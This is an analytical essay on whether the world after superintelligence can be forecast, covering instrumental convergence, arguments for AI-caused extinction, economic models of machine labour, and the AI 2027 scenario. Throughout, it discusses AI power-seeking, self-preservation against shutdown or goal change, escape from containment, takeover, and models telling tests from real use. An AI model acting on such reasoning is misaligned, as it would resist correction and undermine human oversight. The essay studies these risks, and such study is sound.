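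Even when a capable agent's goal is known, Vingean reasoning supports forecasts of its success much better than forecasts of its failure. Arbital calls an agent strongly cognitively uncontainable if it can use facts that people do not know to form plans that they would not recognise as good. Somebody in the 11th century could see why cool river water might cool a house, but would not have understood a sketch of an air conditioner. That person could still have predicted that people with far more knowledge would find better ways to stay cool, but could not safely have predicted that any particular method was the best possible. Similarly, someone can forecast that a superintelligence will escape from a sealed computer without knowing how, but forecasting that it will fail requires ruling out every method, including those that depend on undiscovered facts.

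### Instrumental convergence

Knowing that a superintelligence will get what it wants is of little use without some idea of what it wants. The argument therefore relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and continued operation. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* describes people who find an alien machine whose purpose they cannot guess. If it contains metal pipes and superconducting cables, they can infer that it moves materials and electricity, because doing so would help with a vast range of purposes.

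The computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied this argument to AI in 2008, and Bostrom developed it in 2012. Most goals are easier to achieve for an agent that stays in operation and has more resources and information. Most agents would also have a reason to keep their goals unchanged. For example, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips would probably make fewer if someone switched it off or changed that goal.

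Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or carry on, which lets it choose among nine others. If we know nothing about its goals, each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so there is a 90% chance that it prefers to carry on. With 999 other outcomes instead of nine, the chance is 99.9%.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) considers agents that maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible results weighted by their probability. To represent ignorance about the agents' goals, he treats the goals as random, with no outcome favoured in advance. In one of his senses, an option gives an agent more power than another if it leaves open everything the other does and something more. An agent can never do worse by taking such an option. With some idealisation, survival qualifies because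 an agent that survives can still choose to do nothing, and free information qualifies because an agent can ignore it.

But most choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney describes a case with ten possible outcomes, in which an agent can choose one of two tools. The "veto" rules out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The "boost" makes any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. If one outcome is worth 0 to the agent and the others are worth 1, the veto has an expected utility of 1 and the boost 11/12. If one outcome is worth 1 and the others are worth 0, the veto has an expected utility of 1/9 and the boost 1/4. So an agent that mainly wants to avoid one outcome will choose the veto, and an agent that mainly wants to reach one outcome will choose the boost. We can't tell which tool gives more power without knowing something about the agent's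 goals. Tarsney proves that, because of cases like this, no complete ranking of options by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown.

The exception is absolute power, or something close to it. An agent that could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty would do well whatever it wanted, so most agents would find such power tempting unless they had to sacrifice too much to get it or their prospects were already very good. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be relatively uninformative in a world with many powerful agents, where none can hope for such power. The prediction is therefore most useful in the situation that worries people most, where one machine has a real chance of taking control. Tarsney adds that the exact probability hardly matters there, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligence would seek power is more than enough to worry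 about.

Thorstad (2026) objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that a means can be useful without anyone pursuing it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Predicting catastrophe requires showing that machines would pursue power, and that they would do so to the point where people permanently lost control.

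This is a fair demand, and it moves the dispute to whether developers can give machines values like Thorstad's. He offers some evidence that they can. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours to test treatments. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, whether it would do this, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. The refusal is good evidence that developers do not have to spell out every human value in code. It is much weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do while acting on its own for months, because a system's answers may not match its actions.

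### Easy calls and hard calls

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They distinguish hard calls about the future, such as when superintelligence will arrive, from easy ones. Their example of an easy call, quoted by Quirk in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, is that a particular lottery ticket will lose, even though nobody knows which numbers will come up. "Pathways are harder to predict than endpoints," they write in a passage quoted in *Book Review*, and they consider human extinction a predictable endpoint.

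Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Training gives a superintelligence strange goals that nobody intended or could have predicted.
2. Whatever those goals are, it will want to survive, gather resources and prevent rivals from appearing.
3. Keeping people alive and free is not the best way to achieve almost any such set of goals.
4. The superintelligence is capable enough to get its way.

Step 2 is instrumental convergence. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the book's website, compares it to predicting that drivers will stop for fuel whatever their destination. Step 4 is the chess argument. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the same site, uses the example of Stockfish 17, a modern chess program. The book's authors could not predict its moves in a match, but they would certainly lose.

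The book also tells a story about how extinction might happen, but its authors say the story is not a prediction. *Resources for Part II* explains that each step in a story can be plausible while the whole story is very unlikely. If ten steps each have an 80% chance, for example, the chance that all ten happen is only 11%. The authors still expect extinction because so many other stories also end in it.

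We can predict that a lottery ticket will lose because the draw gives every number the same chance, and that Stockfish will win because its programmers gave it a known aim. Neither reason fully applies to a superintelligence, because nobody knows its aim, but its developers do not pick that aim at random either. Most possible strings of letters are gibberish, yet we don't expect a novelist to write gibberish. Similarly, even if most possible goals would be terrible for people, the goals that developers actually produce might not be.

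Yudkowsky and Soares have a separate argument for step 1. Training rewards behaviour, and many different sets of goals can produce the same behaviour in training but very different behaviour later. Evolution, for instance, selected people for having children, yet people invented birth control. They conclude that an AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". The analogy is a good reason to expect some mismatch between what developers want and what they get, but a much weaker reason to expect one so large that nobody survives it. This is especially so because developers, unlike evolution, can inspect their results and try again, at least while their systems are too weak to stop them.

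The forecast of extinction cannot be more certain than step 1, which is contested. *The Problem* (2024), a statement by MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, lists the wrong-goals claim as a separate point. *Book Review* is largely sympathetic to the book but adds "probably" to the book's conclusion. At least that much qualification seems warranted, whether or not one accepts the complaint that the book's claims are unfalsifiable.

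### From the chessboard to the world

Chess has fixed rules, a known aim and two sides that cannot both win. The sides also start with equal forces, which matters because skill does not guarantee a win from every position. Not even Stockfish can win with only its king left, since a lone king cannot give checkmate. Predicting that a superintelligence would defeat humanity therefore requires knowing that their aims conflict and that the superintelligence starts from a position where it can win, as well as that it is smarter. A machine that runs in one building with a single power switch starts in a weak position, although it might improve that position by being useful and waiting. The argument still supports a conditional forecast that a superintelligence with a known aim, enough means and enough time will probably achieve that aim.

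Real systems may also lack a stable aim. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates AI failures that consistently serve the wrong goal from those that serve no goal. The second kind resembles industrial accidents. The researchers found that models became more incoherent as they reasoned for longer and took more actions. Greater capability had mixed effects on incoherence, depending on the difficulty of the task.

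These results are evidence against treating current models like chess programs with one fixed aim. They are weaker evidence about superintelligence, because a machine that kept losing track of long projects would not far surpass the best humans, some of whom pursue a project for decades. Still, a superintelligence might excel at every project and keep changing its mind about which to pursue, as a person can. We could then predict that it would finish its current task, but not what the world would look like after a thousand such tasks. It would have a use for money and computers throughout, but much less reason to protect its current goals from change.

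There may also be many superintelligences. If Stockfish plays a copy of itself, spectators can predict excellent chess but lose their main reason for predicting a winner. Similarly, in a world of many competing machines, we could still expect strong demand for energy and computer chips, because nearly all the machines would have a use for both, but we could not say which machine, if any, would end up in charge.

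Yudkowsky and Soares reply in a footnote to *Instrumental Convergence* that a coalition of superintelligences that had agreed to divide the available resources would not want to share them with newcomers. That makes sense once the coalition exists, but people would already be there when it formed. Whether people would get a share depends on what they owned and controlled at that time, and on whether any of the coalition's members cared about them.

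Finally, intelligence may have limits. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a round bumper. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown by a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, to the size of a bumper. However intelligent, a player who cannot launch the ball more precisely than that cannot predict its path any further. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* concludes that intelligence brings diminishing returns in chaotic systems, where small differences grow quickly, though the statistics of such systems may remain predictable.

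A superintelligence could often get around this limit by acting instead of forecasting. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* argues that the better an agent can control outcomes, the less it needs long-range forecasts. A player with flippers can respond after each bounce instead of predicting the next 12. Likewise, people can put up a roof without knowing whether it will rain on a given afternoon next year. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* accepts that chaos would limit a superintelligence, but argues that it could still outsmart people and take over.

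Chaos rules out plans that depend on one precise forecast and leave no chance to correct course. A forecaster who knows of such a limit can confidently predict that even a superintelligence will not succeed that way. But people have proved very few such limits, and someone in the 11th century could not have known which ones applied to cooling a house.

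## The case that economics, physics and scenarios still apply

We can make some forecasts about a superintelligent machine without knowing its goals. Its signals cannot travel faster than light, and it can buy electricity only from someone willing to sell it. Several people who answered Hanson's 1998 invitation to criticise Vinge similarly argued that familiar sciences would still describe the world after superintelligence, at least in outline.

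### Fog instead of a wall

Hanson himself criticized Vinge's comparison of people to goldfish, which assumes that minds can be ranked and that no mind can understand one ranked much higher. He thought understanding depends on whether a mind can think abstractly at all. Goldfish don't understand people because they seem to understand nothing abstract. People have general language, so they can follow almost anything that someone explains in enough detail, and they have sciences that describe many kinds of mind besides their own. Hanson expected our view of the future to fade into "a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than end at a wall.

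But following an explanation is much easier than producing it in advance. A good student can follow a proof that she could never have found, and today's forecasters have nobody from the future to explain things to them. Hanson's argument therefore works better as a reply to the claim that people living alongside superintelligent machines could never understand them. For forecasters, it supports the more modest claim that they can know a few general facts about such minds, such as that any mind with limited computing power has to choose how to use it.

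### What physics rules out

The physicist Michael Nielsen objected to what he called the Defeatist Hypothesis, the view that superintelligent machines will be able to do anything physics allows, so there is no point in trying to predict what they will do. He argued that even if the machines will be that capable, people don't yet know everything physics allows, and they can find out more without waiting for the machines.

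His best example dates from 1982, when two groups of researchers proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. The proof used only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. If quantum mechanics is right, no superintelligence will build such a copier. The theory of computation sets limits too. One problem, called Succinct Circuit Value, is to work out the output of an enormous logical circuit from a compressed description of it. Mathematicians have proved that no program on an ordinary computer can solve it efficiently in general.

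Nielsen admitted that such limits were arguably not very interesting, and he was unsure whether people could say much about future social or political institutions. But some physical limits do have social consequences. Light takes about 0.067 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth. To a mind running a million times faster than a human one, the speed Vinge imagined, that delay would feel like

$$0.067 \times 10^6 \approx 67{,}000 \text{ seconds},$$

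or more than 18 hours. Very fast minds that need to talk to each other would therefore have a strong reason to run on computers that are close together, whatever they want to talk about. This could matter to somebody deciding where to build power stations.

### Institutions and physical work

The philosopher Max More had no doubt that AI would eventually reach human level, but he did not think everything would change within weeks of that. A sped-up human mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. A superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, most of which would work at their own pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise around them. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", though he made an exception for the case where advanced robots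 and nanotechnology arrive before superintelligence.

Hanson had a related objection to Vinge's timing. He pointed out that economic progress sped up enormously over the last hundred thousand years although human brains got no faster, and that computers became vastly faster over the twentieth century without much effect on the rate of progress. So there is no simple rule that faster thinking brings faster progress. Finney replied that computers might still have been too weak to matter.

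More's argument is convincing for physical processes. A medical trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however quickly a machine designed the drug. The argument is less convincing for work done entirely on computers, which includes much of AI research, and this is where METR now finds acceleration. Institutions also slow change partly because the people in them can refuse to go along. A superintelligence that could deceive those people, or do without them, would face much less delay. So More's forecast of gradual change depends on people keeping a good deal of control.

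### "Unknowable" as a way to end a discussion

Sandberg complained that many discussions of the singularity ended with the remark that nobody could predict anything beyond it, much as a believer might end one with "It is the Will of God". Hanson agreed. He thought the word "unknowable" had become a mental block for many bright people, and that Vinge's fans regularly rebuked anyone who tried to analyse what came after the singularity, so he asked Vinge to rebuke those fans. Vinge soon settled for "less understandable" instead of "unknowable", as described earlier.

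The complaint is about a claim's effects, not its truth. A doctor who calls a disease incurable may discourage research and still be right. But the doctor can usually point to many failed treatments, whereas in 1998 hardly anyone had seriously tried to analyse a world with superintelligence.

Another contributor in 1998 suggested starting by collecting all the scenarios, listing the questions on which they differ, and making a table with a cell for every combination of answers. Each empty cell is a scenario that nobody has thought through. *Possible Futures* (Borretti, 2026) does something similar with a branching diagram, in which six questions, such as whether anyone builds a superintelligence and whether it has the values its makers intended, lead to ten short scenarios. Such tables and diagrams help people notice possibilities, but they don't show which are likely or what happens in each.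 For that, people have turned to economic models and longer stories.

### An economy of copied minds

Hanson followed his own advice. In *The Age of Em* (2016) he imagined that people learn to scan a human brain in fine detail and build a computer model that behaves as the original did. He called these models ems, short for emulations, and used standard economics to work out what a society of them would be like. One of his conclusions is that wages would fall to roughly the cost of running an em. The reasoning goes:

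1. An em can do a skilled person's job.
2. Copying an em costs almost nothing, apart from the computer that runs the copy.
3. Many employers compete, and nobody manages to restrict copying.
4. While an em earns more than its computer costs to run, somebody can profit by making another copy.
5. The extra copies compete for work, so wages fall until that profit disappears.

Suppose a human lawyer earns $100 an hour and an em lawyer costs $5 an hour to run. Copies of the em would enter the market until the price of an hour's legal work was close to $5. A person who needs $15 an hour for food and rent could no longer live by practising law and would need other income, such as from investments. Hanson expected those investments to do very well, because he guessed that the em economy would double about every month.

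Why might it grow so fast? A reader's comment on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, uses a standard growth model. Normally, if a country keeps adding machines without adding workers, each new machine adds less than the last. If machines can replace workers completely, this stops being true, and output is simply proportional to the stock of machines, $K$. When people reinvest a share $s$ of output and each unit of $K$ produces $A$, the stock grows according to

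$$K'(t) = sA\,K(t),$$

which is exponential growth at a rate that doesn't depend on the human population. If a larger economy also improves its technology faster, the exponent on $K$ rises above 1 and the equation becomes Sandberg's runaway case, at least until something runs out. Another commenter adds an important condition: if running one em takes resources that could support several people, then replacing people with ems is no gain.

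Hanson's assumption that emulations will arrive before other kinds of human-level AI is the one most likely to fail. Nobody has emulated a human brain, while companies have built very capable systems by training neural networks on data. Many of the book's details depend on ems being copies of particular people, with human memories and feelings, so they would not apply if the first human-level machines were something else. The argument about wages would still hold, because it depends only on workers being cheap to copy. It would fail if governments restricted copying, though they would give up a lot of growth by doing so.

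### Machines that can do all the work

The economist Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) does without emulations. Restrepo assumes only that, given enough computing power, machines can do all economically valuable work. He separates bottleneck work, which the economy needs in order to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it could manage without. As computing power increases, machines take over all of the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work. In a simplified version of the long run, output is

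$$Y = A(Q + qL),$$

where $Q$ is total computing power, $L$ is the number of human workers, $q$ is the computing power needed to replace one of them, and $A$ is output per unit of computing power. An employer won't pay a person more than it would cost to buy the equivalent computing power, so the wage is $Aq$. The share of all income that goes to workers is

$$\frac{qL}{Q + qL}.$$

If machines can do 99 times as much work as all human workers together, that share is 1%. If $Q$ then grows tenfold, it drops to about 0.1%. The title comes from this result. If half of all workers stayed home when their share was 1%, output would fall by only half a percent.

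In Restrepo's model, workers' share of income shrinks towards zero but their wage stays at $Aq$, whereas in Hanson's economy the wage collapses. The difference arises because Restrepo assumes that each extra unit of computing power adds as much output as the one before. This is probably his weakest assumption. Land, energy and raw materials on Earth are limited, and if they constrain production, each extra machine worker will add less output than the last, which will push human wages down. The conclusion about workers' *share* is safer, since scarce land doesn't help workers unless they own some. But it could fail if some essential work can only be done by people. For instance, if the law required a human judge for every commercial dispute, judges' pay could rise with the economy.

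Both forecasts leave people dependent on what they own and assume that someone will keep enforcing their ownership. They also assume competition. In 1998 Bostrom thought that economic rationality would make competing superintelligent agents partly predictable, but he suspected that there might not be several of them.

### How AI 2027 was built and what it predicted

Economic models give little detail about who will do what, or when. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues tried to describe this in *AI 2027* (April 2025), a story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Racing a Chinese rival, OpenBrain automates computer programming, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. In one ending, the race continues and people lose control to machines with the wrong goals; in the other, OpenBrain slows down and people stay in charge.

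The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher whose 2021 forecast anticipated chip export controls and $100 million training runs. His co-author Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the forecast could pass for a slightly garbled history of the following years. To write the new scenario, the team described the months up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and repeated the process. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the main parties' decisions, and got comments from more than 100 people.

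The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI to arrive, but their median dates were somewhat later. A forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think there is a 70% chance that human-level AI arrives after 2027. Many readers took 2027 to be the authors' best estimate.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the first part of the story with events. They and a colleague graded it again in August, in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Some of the predictions were very specific:

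| The scenario | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI agents for personal errands appear in mid-2025 but struggle to find users | Much as predicted |
| A score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | About $20 billion |
| A company is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | October 2025 |
| The leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | 0–2 months among the top American companies |
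| AI automates much of coding in early 2026 | "Very on-point", in the authors' judgment |
| China wakes up in mid-2026 and concentrates its AI projects | No sign of it by August |

In the scenario, at the end of 2026, AI makes research on AI software 1.9 times as fast, and the leading company earns $55 billion a year and is worth $2.5 trillion.

### Grading the story

The authors compare their quantitative predictions with real progress and summarize the result as a pace. In February they estimated it at about 65%, so a year of real progress covered about eight months of the story. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July, and to between 70% and 90% in August.

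The figure depends heavily on how the predictions are averaged. In February, averaging over categories of prediction gave between 58% and 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. The AI Futures Project, the forecasters' organisation, preferred the lower figures because nearly half of the individual predictions were about computing power. That is a sensible reason, and the choice made the forecasters' own work look worse. But a single pace also leaves out errors unrelated to speed. For example, the forecast had China's government consolidating its AI projects, which apparently did not happen at all. The forecasters called their prediction of how much the public would care about AI their biggest error, though they suspected that the survey they had chosen was a poor measure.

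Outsiders have also checked the story's predictions. *AI 2027 Tracker* follows 53 of them and reports that risks have been arriving before capabilities. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) is more interesting because its forecasters had found the scenario far-fetched and expected superhuman coders only in 2032. A year later they found an unnerving number of parallels. In the story, for example, a model becomes good at hacking as a side effect of learning to code, and the company later keeps its best model to itself. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had learned to hack in much the same way, and gave only about 40 organisations access to it. FutureSearch now expects superhuman coders a year earlier, in 2031.

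Some of these parallels are loose. In the story, the government and OpenBrain sideline individual "AI safety sympathizers" in 2027. FutureSearch matches this with the Pentagon's decision in February 2026 to label all of Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anyone who looks for matches in a long story will find some, and FutureSearch acknowledges that it's hard to score a story for accuracy. The numbers are better evidence because they were fixed in advance.

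### Objections to the forecast behind the story

A reader of the LessWrong copy of *AI 2027* found a more technical problem. One of the models behind the scenario's dates extrapolates the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. In a large share of the model's simulations, each doubling of this length takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes time $T$ and each later one takes 10% less than its predecessor, then infinitely many doublings take only

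$$T(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = 10T.$$

With $T$ at five months, the model predicts that AI can do tasks of any length within 50 months, whether it starts with tasks of one hour or one second. The reader complained that the forecast therefore hardly depended on how capable AI actually was. One author replied that the dates still varied by several years, but later agreed that the model gave unreasonable results when the starting length was very short.

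This is a serious flaw in a model that was supposed to extrapolate from current ability. It means the model gave less support to 2027 than it seemed to, though it doesn't show that the date was wrong. By August the forecasters were also using two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on company revenue. They were somewhat encouraged that all three gave similar dates. But they chose many of the inputs by judgment, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

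El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, rejected the whole story, arguing that nobody had ever observed sustained self-improvement by machines and that research was getting less productive. Yearly research spending had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, had fallen from 16.1 points to 3.6. MMLU is a bad measure of research productivity, because gains must shrink as scores approach 100%. His point about self-improvement was stronger when he made it in November 2025. A year later, METR estimated that AI was responsible for most of a large speed-up at Anthropic. People still direct the research there, so it isn't the autonomous process El Louadi had in mind, but it is much closer to one than anything he had seen.

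### What the authors now expect

By January 2026, Kokotajlo had pushed back his median date for an automated coder to late 2029. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. His date then moved earlier, to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and to November 2027 in August.

Then METR published its estimate. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that overall progress at Anthropic was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI, which they reckoned was five months ahead of the scenario. (The scenario's figure of 1.9 is for software research alone.) They all now think that a superhuman AI researcher, one that a company would prefer to the best human team, will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They put the chance that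 AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a less than 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. The authors don't yet know what went wrong with it. They made one of their new forecasts with the same model, discarding the simulations that don't fit METR's estimate. This is a reasonable way to use new evidence, but it makes the forecast depend heavily on one report and on a model that was just badly wrong. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks they have moved in the right direction but slightly too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

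### What detail costs and what it buys

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. The qualification matters because every added detail makes a story less probable, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged about their own story of extinction. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance of superintelligence by 2030. Given that, they think there is an 80% chance that an American company builds it, then a 50% chance that China has stolen an earlier version, and then a 50% chance that the American government takes charge of the project. The whole story has a probability of

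$$0.4 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.08,$$

or 8%, which is a fifth of the chance that superintelligence arrives by 2030 at all.

Yet people may find such a story *more* convincing than its first sentence alone. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people at a forecasting conference to estimate the chances of events in the coming year. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would also break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, which cannot be right because both events together cannot be more likely than the break alone. The invasion gave people a reason to expect the break, and they seem to have judged how coherent the story was instead of how likely it was.

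Another drawback of writing a story one period at a time, as the AI 2027 team did, is that choosing the most likely next step each time may not produce the most likely story. Suppose an event with a 60% chance can lead to three equally likely outcomes, while the alternative, with a 40% chance, leads to one particular outcome 90% of the time. Starting with the more likely event gives a story with a probability of 20%, while starting with the alternative can give one with a probability of 36%.

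Detailed scenarios can expose problems that vague claims hide, even though nobody should use them as probability estimates. In AI 2027, OpenBrain catches a misaligned system called Agent-4 and restricts it. A reader asked why Agent-4, which was in charge of cybersecurity, hadn't anticipated this and acted first. A co-author replied that he had considered the objection before publication and offered several possible explanations, including that Agent-4 might be much better at AI research than at corporate politics. Nobody could have raised this objection to the bare claim that superintelligence might be dangerous, and anyone who hopes to restrict a real system will need to answer it.

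Detail also makes disagreement more precise. Someone who finds AI 2027 implausible can name the month in its timeline where they stop believing it, then compare the scenario with what happens that month. Governments and companies can also test their plans against scenarios, even unlikely ones.

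## The case for preparing early

Some people who accept that nobody can describe the world after superintelligence in detail still want governments and companies to prepare for it now. The fullest statement of this view comes from the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse at the research organisation Forethought. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue roughly as follows:

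1. Advanced AI may bring very fast change.
2. Some of the decisions people make during that time will be hard to reverse.
3. Some chances to influence those decisions will close early.
4. Firm evidence that the change is coming may arrive only after they have closed.
5. So people should start preparing while the evidence is still thin.

The premises are much less specific than the story in AI 2027, which makes them easier to defend. But the conclusion follows only if people can also tell, at least roughly, which preparations would help.

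### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine that everything people discovered and invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived in the ten years after 1925. Astronauts would have walked on the moon in mid-1929. About 200 days would have separated the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been different and much riskier.

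The danger comes from technology speeding up while people's thoughts and conversations do not. It would be as if the century had taken its usual hundred years but everyone had been awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If people had sped up by the same amount as technology, history would have gone the same way, only faster.

The number of human researchers grows by at most about 4% a year. In early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the number of AI systems of a given ability that the world could run was growing about 25-fold a year, because each year the software became ten times as efficient and the available computing power grew 2.5-fold. Once machines do as much research as people, total research effort would start to grow far faster than it does now.

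More research effort does not bring progress in proportion. To allow for this, they use the equation

$$\frac{A'(t)}{A(t)} = \alpha\,\left(C^{0.7}P^{0.3}\right)^{0.75}A^{-2.4},$$

where $A$ is the level of technology, $C$ is the amount of thinking that goes into research, $P$ is the amount of physical work and equipment, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The negative exponent on $A$ means that each advance makes the next one harder, as Thorstad also argues. If $P$ stays fixed, technology advances ten times as fast only when there is about 80 times as much thinking, and the number rises as $A$ does. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for a 10,000-fold increase over the decade. Even their cautious projection has AI research effort growing ten billion-fold in the ten years after machines match human researchers.

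That is a huge margin, but it depends on the equation's assumption that extra thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. If some experiments are both slow and indispensable, as More argued, that assumption fails. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect a smaller speed-up in drug development than in mathematics or computer science. A century of progress in a decade is therefore much easier to believe for software than for medicine.

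The argument for preparing early holds even without the full tenfold speed-up, because institutions already struggle at today's pace. During the COVID pandemic, the American drug regulator held its key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is a rule requiring at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. If technology moved even three times as fast, a month's delay would matter as much as a three-month delay does now.

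### Decisions that last

Lock-in is a state of affairs that is very hard to reverse once established. MacAskill and Moorhouse think an intelligence explosion could produce it in several ways. A dictator today depends on soldiers and officials, who may refuse an order or change sides, but an army of drones trained to obey him would not. He could also store a copy of a perfectly loyal AI system and keep replacing his workforce with fresh copies to keep its loyalty from drifting. Two countries could build machines to enforce a treaty forever, even if both later regretted it.

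Permanent lock-in seems unlikely, though, while technology is still changing fast. The dictator's machines might lose to a rival's better ones, or an enemy might find a flaw that every copy shares. Lock-in that lasts for thousands of years probably requires one group or alliance to have no serious rivals left.

But decisions can last a long time without anything so dramatic. The last major international agreement on outer space has been effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years. Countries wrote it when hardly anyone was thinking about mining asteroids, and it will shape the argument about who may mine them. This milder lock-in is common, and it is enough to make premise 2 true.

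### Chances that close

Some opportunities disappear because somebody else sets the rules first. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected countries to make major new agreements about space by around 2027, which could become precedents for dividing up far larger resources later. Others disappear because people need years to use them. Politicians and chief executives often stay in their jobs for several years, so if superintelligence arrives soon, some of the people who will decide how to use it are already in those jobs.

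Waiting can also make bargains impossible. Suppose a country thinks it has a 20% chance of winning the race to superintelligence and controlling everything afterwards. It would probably prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources, since the first fifth would be worth far more to it than the last. Its rivals might accept a guaranteed share for the same reason. Once the race is over, the winner no longer has this reason to share.

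But the winner also has less reason to keep its promise. If superintelligence makes one country so strong that it needs nothing from the others, a treaty signed before the race may not restrain it. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that making such promises credible is very hard, and they hope AI itself might help. I think another of their examples doesn't depend on that hope.

Today, machine learning researchers can refuse as a group to work for a company that does things they consider unacceptable. They will lose most of that influence once machines can do their jobs.

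### What people can leave to superintelligence

An obvious objection to preparing early is that most of the work can wait. If the first superintelligence has the wrong goals and takes over, preparations for other problems will have been useless. If it has the right goals, it can solve those problems far better than people can. On this view, only alignment, the work of giving it the right goals, is worth doing now.

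MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems can wait until superintelligence can help. Spending more on searching for new drugs by hand, for example, has limited value if AI will soon search much faster. But they think people should start work now on a problem if it will arrive before superintelligence can help, or if some chances to solve it will be gone by then. They also favor work that would bring that help sooner, improve it or give more people access to it.

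Their test gives different answers for different problems. A group might use AI well short of superintelligence to seize a country. Nobody could then count on a later superintelligence to restore democracy, because the same group would probably control it, so this problem can't wait. Nanotechnology will probably come late, so they see limited value in preparing for it now. People could postpone the problem of how to settle other star systems by agreeing not to send probes beyond the Solar System without wide approval until superintelligence can advise on how to share what is there.

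The test is sensible, but applying it requires forecasting the order of events. Putting off preparing for nanotechnology would be a serious mistake if it came before superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly guard against this by recommending that at least a few people become experts in each problem, including those that look distant.

### Evidence that comes too late

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence dilemma. Governments that act too early, on thin evidence, may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for firm evidence may act too late and leave people exposed to serious harm. MacAskill and Moorhouse stress the second danger, writing that it is too late to buy home insurance once smoke is creeping under the kitchen door.

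AI companies have already had to act without firm evidence. In 2025, several released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Better tests may not solve this problem, as Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability might go unnoticed.

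Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, expects several basic disputes about AI to remain open until it is too late to change course. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay for TIME, Irving (2026) puts the chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone at about 50%. He says this figure is imprecise and reflects those open disputes. He wants a pause in AI development now.

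He had explained part of his reasoning to Tom Reed in a podcast interview that June. All the evidence about whether alignment methods work comes from models that are weaker than people in important respects. The methods might stop working when machines become better than their supervisors, and no experiment on today's models can show what happens then. A company that fails to make a model more capable notices and tries again, but it may not get another try if it fails to align a superintelligence.

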